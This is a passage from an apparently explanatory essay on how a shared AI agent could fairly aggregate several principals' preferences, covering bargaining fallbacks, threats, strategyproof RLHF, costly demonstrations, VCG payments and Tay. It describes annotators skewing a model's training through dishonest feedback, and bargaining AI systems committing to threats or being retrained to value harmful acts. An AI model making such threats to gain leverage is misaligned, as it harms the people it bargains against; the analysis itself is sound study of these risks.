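Repeated questions would also show whether strength of preference is spread symmetrically enough for the sign estimator to work. Researchers could compare noise and hesitation with what each person would pay to get their way, to test whether these signals track strength of preference equally well in different people. But a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so this test also requires comparing one person's gain with another's.

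A rough comparison may be enough. Any weight for Cleo between about 1.77 and 2.5 leads to X, so someone who puts it at 1.9 and someone who puts it at 2.3 would both choose X. Evidence that narrows the range of plausible weights can settle a particular decision even if nobody finds the exact weight.

Data can't settle how much a measured difference ought to count. Shirali and colleagues, who favour averaging, call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Suppose a perfect instrument showed that Cleo feels every gain and loss ten times as strongly as Ana. A utilitarian would multiply Cleo's utilities by ten. Someone who thinks each principal has an equal claim on the agent would not, even if both accepted the instrument's readings.

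## What is the fallback, and who can shape it?

To apply the Nash rule, the agent must know what Ana and Cleo would each get without an agreement, though it doesn't need a common scale for their utilities. So far this fallback has been Z, worth 0 to everyone. Other fallbacks are defensible, and which option the agent chooses depends heavily on the fallback it uses.

### Six possible fallbacks

The table shows what the Nash rule picks under six fallbacks when lotteries are allowed. Three rows need extra assumptions: Ana alone could buy a lesser assistant worth 4 to her, Ana and Ben could hold Cleo at −11 in a conflict, and the impartial minimum is 4 for each person.

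| Fallback | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Choice | Cleo expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0, 0, 0 | 86% X, 14% Y | 3.3 |
| Each acts alone | 4, 0, 0 | X | 3.0 |
| Open conflict | 0, 0, −11 | 47% W, 53% X | −3.1 |
| Random dictator | 15.3, 15.3, −5 | 61% W, 39% X | −5.0 |
| Each person's worst efficient result | 6, 6, −10 | 59% W, 41% X | −4.7 |
| Impartial minimum | 4, 4, 4 | 7% X, 93% Y | 4.9 |

As a fallback, the status quo is closest to Nash's 1950 model and fairly easy to observe, but it favours whoever is already doing well, even if they got there by taking from the others.

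One possible fallback is a Nash equilibrium, the usual prediction of what happens if each principal acts alone. This fallback favours principals who need the others least. Treutlein calls it a natural option but finds a serious problem when there are three or more principals, because two of them may cooperate in a way that harms a third. In some such cases, every agreement that improves on the equilibrium gives some subgroup a reason to break away.

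Using a random dictatorship as the fallback favours people with common tastes, such as Ana and Ben, who both want W, even though the method sounds impartial. It also leaves little to negotiate, because all three people prefer an efficient lottery to the fallback only if the lottery gives W a chance between 61.1% and 61.5%.

An impartial minimum is what everyone should have, however strong or weak their position. Philosophers in the social contract tradition have defended versions of it, and it favours those who would otherwise have least. Using it as the fallback does more for them than a floor at the same level. A floor of 4 would give Cleo exactly 4 if the status quo were the fallback, but she expects 4.9 if everyone's fallback is 4, because the rule also gives her a share of the gains above 4. But "4 for each" again assumes a common scale, so a designer would probably have to define the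 minimum in money or services.

### When there is no fact about the fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where they treat the moral theories a person is unsure about as bargainers. Their rule raises each theory's gain over the fallback to the power of the person's confidence in that theory, then multiplies the results. But theories don't negotiate, so we can't observe what would happen if they failed to agree. As possible fallbacks, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider "doing nothing", a random dictator, and the "anti-utopia point", which gives each bargainer its worst available result. They find no uniquely compelling choice.

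An option can easily distort the anti-utopia point. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is undecided between a theory that all sentient animals count morally and a theory that only humans do.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

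Suppose the grant-maker finds the theories equally likely. Without the rat experiments, the worst results are 10 and 0, so the disease programme wins, with gains of 5 and 9. With them, the worst results are −50 and 0. The product of the gains is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme, so cash wins. Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but listing them works like a threat against the theory that counts harm to rats.

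Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to consider only the worst results among efficient options. That change leaves Cleo worse off. If Z counts, the worst results for Ana, Ben and Cleo are 0, 0 and −10, and Cleo expects about −2.5. If only efficient options count, the worst results for Ana and Ben rise to 6 while Cleo's stays at −10, and she expects −4.7.

The fallback can also let a theory that the person barely believes determine the decision. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a theory that scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, and 1% sure of a theory that scores A at 0 and B at 1. If the fallback scores −100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the rule picks B for certain. The fallback is so much worse than either option on the first theory that this theory has too little bargaining power to secure any chance of A.

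Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the standard approach, which puts the theories' scores on a common scale and averages them. They acknowledge that bargaining avoids comparing units between theories and is somewhat less prone to letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything, but they have two main complaints about it.

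One problem is that the rule favors compromise without distinguishing a real compromise from a gamble. If value rises in proportion to spending, splitting a charity budget between two causes scores no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Most people who want to split the budget would not be happy with the coin toss.

The other complaint is that the result depends on how one divides up decisions. Suppose a person must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend money on preventing extinction or on helping homeless people. One theory cares mostly about extinction, and an equally likely one cares mostly about not killing. If the rule is applied to each question separately, it tosses a fair coin for each, which is worth 0 on average to both theories in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers. When applied to both questions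 at once, it lets the two die and spends the money on preventing extinction, which is worth 9 to both theories.

The second complaint applies to an agent that makes thousands of decisions for a company, since it can't bargain over all of them at once. The lack of a natural fallback is less of a problem for companies and states, which can walk away from a real negotiation, but it is a problem for a public chatbot, whose millions of users never negotiated anything.

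### Nash's model of threats

Where people can walk away, they may also be able to change what happens when they do. Nash's 1953 paper models this for two people. Each chooses a threat that they must carry out if there is no deal. They tell each other their threats, and then each demands a certain utility. If the demands are compatible, both people get what they demanded. Otherwise, both threats are carried out. The threats therefore determine the fallback, and people choose them for their effect on the final bargain.

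We can apply this to Ana, Ben and Cleo by treating Ana and Ben as one side. Suppose they can credibly threaten to hold Cleo at −11 without losing anything themselves. W now leaves her 1 above her fallback, so the Nash rule no longer rules it out. Her gain from X rises from 3 to 14, and the product for X is 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008. A lottery with a 47% chance of W and a 53% chance of X has gains of about 14.2, 13.7 and 7.9, for a product of about 1,520. The rule therefore selects that lottery, and Cleo's expected utility falls from about 3.3 to about −3.1, which leaves her worse off than if no one had offered her a deal. Treutlein likewise shows that a bargain based on threats can leave someone with less than they would get if everyone acted alone.

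Banning lotteries gives her only limited help. Among single options, X still beats W by 1,008 to 400, but W would win by 1,200 to 1,152 if Ana and Ben could hold her fallback at −13.

Cleo can make threats too. If she could also hold Ana and Ben at −11, the chance of W would fall to about 15% and her expected utility would be about 1. So all three have a reason to acquire ways of hurting each other that they hope never to use. This is different from lying about one's fallback, because a real threat changes the outcome even when it is reported honestly.

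### Values that ignore threats

The CoCo (cooperative–competitive) value applies to two people who can pay each other, and it makes the role of threats explicit. Each person gets half of the largest total they could achieve together, plus half of what they would win in a contest where each tries to maximise their own result minus the other's. The post series *Unifying Bargaining* connects this value with the Nash rule.

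Suppose Bob enjoys playing the drums, which is worth £10 to him and costs his neighbour Alice £40. If he stays quiet, both get £0, and their combined payoff is as high as it can be. In the contest, Bob would drum and finish £50 ahead of Alice (10 − (−40)), so she should pay him half of that, £25, to stay quiet. Now suppose Bob buys a siren that would cost Alice £1,000 and give him no pleasure. He would finish £1,000 ahead in the contest, so the payment rises to £500.

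Diffractor (2022) objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so avoiding this result means dropping one. Diffractor drops the axiom that extra options never make you worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver will sensibly give way. Once the car has a wheel, the other driver can ask that they take turns giving way. An extra option can therefore reasonably leave you worse off.

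Diffractor proposes a fallback in which each person does what is really best for them if talks fail. Bob would drum, because the siren brings him no benefit. That leaves him with £10 and Alice with −£40, a total of −£30. If Bob stays quiet instead, the total rises by £30, and splitting that gain equally gives him £10 plus £15, or £25, with or without the siren.

There are often several such equilibria, however, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. Ana and Ben do equally well whether they hold Cleo at −11 or leave her alone, so both are equilibria, and the threat can become the fallback. If carrying it out made them even slightly worse off, it would no longer be an equilibrium, and Cleo would expect 3.3. If they enjoyed it even slightly, it would be the only fallback, and she would expect −3.1.

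A later variant, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), avoids such jumps. It averages over who moves first and lets the first mover pay the other just enough to do what is best for both. If only Bob can act and Alice can only pay, she owes him £10, the value to him of his favourite option.

| Method | Alice pays, without the siren | With the siren |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | £25 | £500 |
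| Equilibrium fallback, equal split | £25 | £25 |
| ROSE value | £10 | £10 |

One drawback of the ROSE value is that a baker with a spare loaf he can't eat or sell elsewhere would get almost nothing for it, however hungry the customer, because his best alternative is worth nothing. He can avoid this by agreeing a price before he bakes. The proof of threat resistance also covers only threats from people who can destroy others' utility without losing any of their own. Where people can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, so they still have to bargain over which one to use.

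### Refusing just often enough

A person who faces an unfair offer can accept it, which rewards the other side, or always refuse, which may lose a deal over a small disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested refusing just often enough that the other side expects to gain no more from an unfair offer than from a fair one.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Bob thinks £50 each is fair, but Alice demands £60. If Bob accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, Alice expects slightly less than £50, so she would have done better to offer an equal split. Bob expects about £33, less than the £40 he would get by accepting for certain. He gains from this policy only if Alice expects him to follow it and changes her offer.

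It works fairly well when people honestly disagree. Each person can limit the other to what they consider fair. Suppose Bob believes in an even split of the £100, and Alice sincerely believes she should get £60. Alice then expects just under £50 and Bob just under £40, so they lose about a tenth of the money. If she believes she deserves £90, the limits are £50 for her and £10 for him, and they lose about 40%.

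The policy can leave Cleo worse off. Suppose she considers the status quo bargain fair, and under it Ana expects 8.6 and Ben 7.7. Ana and Ben instead demand the lottery between W and X, which would give them about 14.2 and 13.7. If Cleo accepts with a probability of 56%, both expect less than under the fair deal. But she gets −11 whenever she refuses, so if they make the demand anyway, she expects about −6.6 instead of the −3.1 she would expect if she always accepted.

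The policy also requires each side to see what the other has demanded. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a responder who can accept or contest a claim but sees it only imperfectly. Conflict can then occur even when each side knows exactly what the other wants, and noisier observation makes it more likely. If the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter greedy claims as long as the claimant sees the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. A shared agent should therefore probably show its principals a common record of who asked for what.

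### Commitments and altered values

Asking what people would "really" do if talks failed works less well when they can bind themselves in advance. A reply to Diffractor's post points out that an agent free to choose its whole policy could choose to drive straight in Chicken whatever happens, because that policy gets it the better result, and its threat would then be sincere. The other driver can adopt a policy of ignoring threats, but if neither swerves, they crash. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that early advanced AI systems might make incompatible demands of this kind, with great-power conflict as one possible result.

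A single shared agent has an advantage because its designers can fix its policy before the principals make any threats. They can publish a rule that it will never carry out a threat or give anyone a better deal for making one. If Ana and Ben can't harm Cleo without the agent, this rule removes their threat. If they can, the agent will still offer the fair lottery, but they may reject it and carry out the threat themselves.

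Principals can also change what they want, or what their own AI systems want, before the bargaining starts. Suppose Bob trains the assistant that negotiates for him to value sounding the siren at £1,000. Sounding it is now the assistant's honest first choice, so it belongs in the equilibrium fallback, and under the ROSE value Alice must pay £1,000. Probabilistic refusal doesn't help if Alice works out the fair price from the assistant's values. Under the CoCo value, Bob could already get £500 without changing anyone's values.

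One remedy is to bargain with an altered system as if it still had the values of the person who altered it. Alice would then owe Bob's assistant only what she owed Bob. But she would have to know the system's history and distinguish strategic changes from ordinary ones, such as when a person takes up the drums in good faith and comes to want different things.

### Those with nothing to bargain with

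Bargaining can treat someone badly even without threats or lies. Suppose Ana and Ben can bring about W without the agent's help or Cleo's consent. If the fallback is what happens when each side acts alone, it is W, with utilities of 20 each for Ana and Ben and −10 for Cleo. W is Pareto-optimal, so the Nash rule leaves Cleo at −10.

Slate Star Codex's *The Invisible Nation* (2014) argues that in an imagined society where nobody uses force and everyone keeps their agreements, people with more power and money would still end up with more of the utility. Small children, animals and people not yet born would do even worse, because they have nothing to offer or withhold. They would benefit only if someone who can bargain cares about them.

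Contractualists, who base morality on what people could agree to, reply that only agreements made under fair conditions count. Rawls's choosers have no bargaining power, and since any of them might turn out to be Cleo, they have a strong reason to reject W. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier lets people know their own strengths but restricts the fallback. Roughly, nobody may bargain from an advantage they gained by making another person worse off than if the two had never interacted, unless that was the only way to avoid a loss of their own. This would rule out the threat to hold Cleo at −11. It would also rule out W as a fallback if W benefits Ana and Ben at her expense.

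Rawls's reply protects the weak by building equality into the conditions of the agreement, so bargaining no longer justifies the result. Gauthier wanted to justify morality to people who care only about themselves, but his restriction binds them only towards those they hope to cooperate with, so it doesn't protect someone who has nothing to offer. In *Gauthier and Nash*, Binmore tries to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people constrained only by rational self-interest. To do this, he has to explain why the strong would agree to bargain as if they might be weak.

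The developers of a shared agent can avoid some of this because they decide who counts as a principal and what fallback each one gets. They could give Cleo a fallback of 0 even though Ana and Ben have the power to leave her with −10. But Ana and Ben would then expect 8.6 and 7.7 from the agent, compared with 20 each from going ahead without it. Cleo's protection would therefore last only if a law, a contract or some other outside force stopped them from imposing W.

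## What does honesty cost when systems learn from feedback, and what lowers the cost?

An agent that gives everyone a fair fallback still has to find out what they want. If it learns this from comparisons or demonstrations, principals can mislead it by picking answers they don't prefer or demonstrating a way of working they don't favour. A strategyproof training method would remove the incentive to mislead it, but can make the trained system much worse for nearly everyone.

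### One dishonest annotator

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care what the trained model will do and choose their feedback to influence it. In the paper's model, k annotators each compare n pairs of answers. An annotator's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as its length and politeness, and each annotator has their own weights. A dishonest annotator compares answers as though they had different weights.

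Suppose a method maximises total utility, as one version of Zhong and colleagues' algorithm does. Answer A has 0.5 of each of two features, while answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Alice cares only about the first feature and Bob only about the second. A is worth 0.5 to each of them, and B is worth 0.75 to Alice and nothing to Bob, so the method picks A. If Alice answers as though she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, A seems worthless to her. A's total then drops to 0.5, and B wins with 0.75. The same lie can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, because Alice then looks like the worst-off person under A.

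Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single liar can do far more damage than this, making the result almost arbitrarily bad. They use an example of the following form. Suppose the method accepts weights of up to 10. Ten of eleven annotators value answer A at just under 1 each and get nothing from B. The eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a lot of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator answers as though only bullet points mattered, with a weight of 10, B narrowly beats A with a reported total of 10, and the true total falls from nearly 10 to 0.01.

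The trick works because the honest annotators' preferences are mild compared with the strongest preference the method accepts. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length, as in the heart-transplant work described earlier, would prevent this particular trick, but it would also remove information about how strongly each person cares.

### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total utility, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a vote into a training problem with one prompt and at least four possible answers. Each voter becomes an annotator who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method has to pick an answer for every such group of annotators, so it also works as a strategyproof voting rule. If it doesn't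 use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one annotator is a dictator or at most two answers can ever win.

Suppose the method has a dictator whose favourite answer is worthless to everyone else. Everyone else's favourite is the dictator's second choice, which the dictator values almost as much as the first. The method picks the dictator's favourite, for a total of 1, when the second choice would have given almost k. If instead only two answers can win, suppose everyone agrees that two other answers are best. The total is then close to 0, when almost k was again possible.

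The published argument for methods that use chance has a gap because it relies on the claim that any strategyproof rule is a random draw among dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners. Gibbard's theorem also allows other strategyproof rules in which only one person's ballot counts. For example, the agent could draw an annotator at random and toss a fair coin between that person's first and second choices. Nobody gains by lying, because an honest ballot already gives the person drawn their two best answers. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, each annotator has a private favourite and all of them share the same second choice. The coin picks the shared answer half the time, so this rule gets about half of the best total, far more than 1/k when k is large.

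A different example restores the bound for methods that use only rankings. Each annotator has 99 private favourites and ranks the shared answer 100th, though it is still worth almost 1 to everyone. We can let the method shuffle the names of the answers first, since this doesn't change its worst case. After shuffling, a rule that depends on one ballot can't give 100th place a better chance than any higher place, or people would lie about their order. The shared answer therefore wins at most 1% of the time under that rule, and a rule with two possible winners will rarely include it. As we add private favourites, the expected total falls towards 1, while the shared answer would give almost k. This argument doesn't cover methods that use chance and also respond to strength of preference, because Gibbard's result for rankings doesn't apply to them.

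With k annotators and non-negative utilities, random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total utility in expectation. Each annotator i has a 1/k chance of having their favourite answer picked, and that answer is worth at least as much to i as the answer with the best total. Counting only these benefits, the expected total is already at least 1/k of the best total. A fixed dictator doesn't guarantee this, because the dictator may care about almost nothing while others care a great deal.

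The guarantee no longer holds when utilities can be negative. In the earlier case where 99 people each gain 1 and one person loses 1,000, doing nothing gives a total of 0, while random dictatorship gives an expected total of about −892. But 1/k is only a worst case. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, random dictatorship gives an expected total of 25.7 out of a possible 30, although it leaves Cleo at −5.

### A median that resists exaggeration

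To get past the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can raise or lower each feature of its answers, on average, without affecting the others. The achievable combinations of features then form a box. Length and politeness may well be independent, but a model often can't be both as helpful as possible and as safe as possible on a dangerous request.

When each feature can vary independently within a fixed range (a box), the best policy for any set of weights pushes each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative, whatever the weight's size. The agent can therefore take the median of the annotators' weights for each feature, which amounts to a majority vote on whether to push that feature up or down. As with the shared assistant's spending limit, nobody can gain by exaggerating.

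In practice the agent has to estimate the weights from comparisons. The algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. For each annotator, find the weights that make their recorded picks most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the annotator was answering by. The region shrinks as the annotator makes more comparisons.
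3. Take one point from each annotator's region and find the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives the set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value under any plausible median.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Estimation makes the method only approximately strategyproof. If Cleo mildly prefers short answers, her region may include some positive weights, and she can move it clear of zero by exaggerating. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most an annotator can gain by lying is

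κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the policies the model might adopt. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons have to cover every policy, not only the best one, because a lie could push the model towards any of them. Annotators can't change κ, since the developers choose the pairs.

The second bound limits how far average utility falls short of the best possible. It has the form

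√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term falls as annotators join, but the second rises. To keep the second term steady when the number of annotators doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons, so the total number rises eightfold. Even if all the annotators want exactly the same thing, the factor of k remains. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the bound also holds when annotators exaggerate, because nobody gains by reversing the sign of a weight.

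The bound also assumes that the median of many annotators' weights is close to their average, which is true when the weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. If two thirds of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and one third give it −5, the average is −1 and the median is 1, however many annotators there are. The algorithm will then push the feature up, even though pushing it down would raise average utility. This is the familiar problem of a majority with little at stake outvoting a minority with a lot at stake. The method is supported only by proofs, so developers would need to check both the box and the symmetry on real preferences before relying on it.

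### Demonstrations that cost something

Annotators who lie when comparing options usually lose nothing directly. But someone who shows a robot how to do a job often has to live with the result of their own demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues use this to give people an incentive to demonstrate honestly.

They use the term "multi-principal assistance game" for the general setting in which one agent has to learn what several people value in order to help them. In the case they analyse, everyone first demonstrates the task, and the agent then tries to maximise the total of the utilities it has inferred.

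The learning method matches the average of the demonstrations. To make that average t, one of N people would need to demonstrate N × t minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. Suppose three people show a robot how to use an hour for cleaning. Ana and Ben each spend 10 minutes on the kitchen, and Cleo wants the robot to spend 30. If she honestly spends 30, the average is about 17. To raise it to 30, she would need to spend 3 × 30 − 20 = 70 minutes. She only has an hour, so she spends all of it in the kitchen and gets an average of about 27. With many features and possible routes, finding the feasible demonstration closest to the ideal one becomes a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

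Lying doesn't always help, even against this method. In an earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues computed one person's best route across a small grid. The honest route was best when the other person had similar tastes, but not when the two people's tastes differed sharply.

Cleo's trick also leaves the rest of her home dirty that day. To take account of this, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person maximises

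β × (utility of their own demonstration) + (utility of what the agent does afterwards).

Suppose each demonstration is a single action and utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M. Choosing anything but a favourite action costs at least β, and the agent's response can be worth at most M. If β is greater than M, lying therefore never pays, whatever rule the agent uses to learn from the demonstrations. (If someone has several equally good favourites, which one they should show may still depend on the others.)

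Fickinger and colleagues state the same bound for longer demonstrations, but it seems too low. Over T steps the agent's behaviour can be worth up to T × M, while a small lie may still lose the liar only β, so the argument requires β to exceed T × M. With 40 steps and utilities up to 10, β must exceed 400 rather than 10. If utilities needn't be whole numbers, the single-action bound becomes M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best action. This bound can be very large when someone is nearly indifferent between the two.

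A smaller β still helps. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, the option with the most votes wins, and the agent breaks ties at random. Each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Lying can help a voter only when one of the other two votes for that voter's second choice and the other votes for the third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while switching to the second choice makes it win. If there is no penalty for lying, switching helps when the second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for exactly 1/3 of possible utilities.

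The share of utilities for which lying can help the voter falls from 1/3 to 1/9 if voting for an option also gives the voter its utility directly, with β = 1. A voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 then gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 from honesty and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from switching, so this voter does better by voting honestly. A voter with 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 still does better by switching. In a simulated grid world, the dishonest person switched to honest demonstrations when β rose above about 100, and total utility increased markedly.

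In the earlier paper, the relative importance of the demonstrations grows with how many times a person does the task and shrinks with how many times the agent acts afterwards. The method therefore suits a worker who does a job all year and occasionally gets help from a robot. It is little help to a chatbot user whose few clicks may affect answers for years.

Honest demonstrations also show only what people like best. If one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle action has the largest total, but neither person will demonstrate it.

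To learn more than each person's favourite action, Fickinger and colleagues let people take turns over several rounds. The agent carries out a person's chosen action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer good results sooner then work through their options from best to worst. An action earns 1 point from a person who chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. There is an even chance that the agent stops during the rounds and picks an action completely at random. Otherwise, it draws an action at the end with probability proportional to its points.

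With m actions, this procedure's expected total utility is within a factor of c√(m log m) of the best achievable total, for some constant c. Unlike the 1/k bound, this guarantee doesn't weaken as more people join. But it relies on a common scale, because it assumes each person's utilities add up to the same amount, and everyone may have to act m times before the agent decides.

### Charging people for their effect on others

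Charging money is another way to make lying expensive. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the agent picks the option with the highest total reported value, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo's utilities are amounts in pounds. With honest reports, the agent picks W.

| Person | Best total for the other two on their own | Their total under W | Payment |
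|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £11 | £10 | £1 |
| Ben | £12 | £10 | £2 |
| Cleo | £40 | £40 | £0 |

Cleo can still make the agent pick X by reporting −25 for W, the lie that helped her when the agent only added up reports. But X gives Ana and Ben a total of £17 instead of £40, so she would owe £23. She would end up with £3 − £23 = −£20, which is worse than the −£10 she gets by being honest.

The same reasoning applies to every possible lie. After the payment, a person ends up with their own true utility, plus the total utility the others report, minus an amount that person can't influence. They therefore want the agent to maximise their true utility plus everyone else's reported utility, which is what it does if they are honest.

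This makes honesty compatible with choosing the option with the largest total, but it leaves Cleo at −£10. If the agent compensated her with the £3 it collects, she could raise her compensation to £7 by reporting −£12 for W, so the money has to go elsewhere. Ana and Ben can also cheat together by each reporting £40 for W, so that neither pays anything.

The method requires that people can pay and that they value each pound equally, however much they have already paid. Even then, choosing the outcome with the largest total value in pounds favours richer people, who can spend more to get their way. Fickinger and colleagues warn that willingness to pay is hard to link to utility when people's wealth differs, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for training models. Payments seem more realistic for a few companies sharing one agent than for users of a free chatbot.

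Some researchers train neural networks to set the payments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this work, which mostly concerns auctions. Researchers train the networks to keep regret low, where regret is the most a person could gain by lying. Measuring regret requires a computer search for the best lie. If the search misses that lie, honesty appears to be the best choice when it isn't, so designers need to test the network with stronger searches than they used in training. They can instead build the network so that honesty is always best, but this limits the rules it can learn.

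### Giving accurate workers more influence

A platform can also reward honesty with influence over later decisions. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proposes this for questions whose answers become known later. For example, a navigation company asks drivers whether a route is congested, uses their answers to train a language model, and then checks them against road sensors.

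Each worker reports a probability, and the platform averages the reports using a weight for each worker. It then updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α is a small positive number and the error is the gap between the worker's report and the true answer, coded as 0 or 1. Hao and Duan assume that workers want the largest possible weight over time.

Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 1, it rises to 0.4. A person's expected squared error is always lowest when they report their true belief, so honesty gives her the largest expected weight.

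Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. Hao and Duan give an example in which a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same worker expects a weight of 0.3 if she honestly reports 0.6, and 0.6 if she claims 0.8. Hedge, a common method that shrinks weights exponentially as squared error grows, also rewards some exaggeration. A method that infers the right answer from the workers' reports gives them a reason to agree with the majority.

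Hao and Duan prove that, with N workers and T rounds, the platform's total squared error under their method exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For 50 workers and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.04 per round. The median can't match this, even when every worker is honest, because it never learns to follow the most accurate one. In a simulation with five workers, their method gave the most accurate worker over 90% of the total weight within 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, a modified version gave that worker nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Occasional mistakes in the later checks do limited harm, because if the platform records the wrong answer with probability ε, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε.

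The method works only when there is a right answer to check reports against, so it can't be used for most conflicts between principals. No observation could show that Ana was wrong to want W. On questions of value, giving one person 90% of the weight would be close to dictatorship. The method also requires workers to care only about their weight. Someone who wants a particular result could gain influence through years of accurate reports and then use it for one well-timed lie.

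In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) estimate how reliable each user's feedback is without knowing the right answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, but nobody checks whether they read them. Cai and Li suggest generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If people who pay attention prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random, and developers can drop that person's data.

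This method can catch carelessness, but it isn't designed to catch lies. A user who answers ordinary questions well and lies about one political topic would pass easily. A careful user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style might fail, so the filter could also remove a minority's honest feedback.

### Do people manipulate feedback in practice?

The works discussed here offer very little evidence that annotators lie to steer a model. Their clearest real case is Tay, the Twitter chatbot. Fickinger and colleagues note that the pranksters who targeted it wanted offensive entertainment and sent extreme messages in very large numbers. Tay shows that people will coordinate to corrupt a system that learns from them, at least when doing so is free, anonymous and fun, but we can't infer from it how often paid annotators distort their judgements to get a model they like better.

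Fickinger and colleagues claim that Tay's problem wouldn't have occurred if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. This is plausible for pranks, but a threat to someone's job also discourages sincere, unpopular opinions, so it would make feedback politer without necessarily making it more honest. If people could open as many accounts as they liked, neither penalties for lying nor using the median would stop a group from outnumbering everyone else, and a group with most of the accounts would control the median.

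Hao and Duan cite two other examples. Weather forecasters may exaggerate the chance of rain, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk make false claims about their background or experience to qualify for better-paid tasks. The workers were not trying to change a model's behaviour, and forecasters may exaggerate because the public complains more about unexpected showers than about unexpected sunshine. Campaigns to raise or lower ratings on review sites are more like feedback to an AI system, but they too are only an analogy.

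An experiment could test whether annotators lie strategically. Researchers would first ask annotators to rank possible policies for a model in private. They would then tell a random half that their comparisons will train a model that makes decisions affecting them, and tell the other half that the comparisons are only practice. If annotators lie strategically, the first group's comparisons should depart further from their private rankings, in directions that help them get what they want. Repeating the test with a penalty for bad demonstrations, or with payments, would show whether these remedies, which work in proofs, also work on people.

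## What the rules do with real people's preferences

Researchers can use choices that people have already made to calculate how each rule would treat those people, without running an experiment on lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for choices between kidney patients, recipients of donated food, answers from language models, and groups in trolley problems, where only one of two groups can survive.

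### One vector for everyone's welfare

The study uses the set-up described earlier, in which each person's utility from a choice between two options is a weighted sum of features such as length and politeness. A person's welfare is the average utility an AI model gives them minus the average they would get if it chose by coin toss, so it is negative when the coin would have served them better.

To work out everyone's welfare, we only need to know how much more of each feature the model delivers than the coin would. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this list of amounts the model's impact. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every person, even if their parameters differ.

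Suppose an assistant gets two kinds of question equally often. For one kind, it chooses between two answers that differ only in length, by 4 units. For the other, it chooses between two answers that differ only in politeness, also by 4 units. If it always picks the longer answer, it delivers 2 units more length on half of the questions than choosing by coin flip would on average, or 1 unit more across all questions. If it always picks the shorter one, it delivers 1 unit less. Let x be the average extra length and y the average extra politeness, both relative to the coin flip. Each can independently take any value from −1 to 1, so the possible impacts fill a square.

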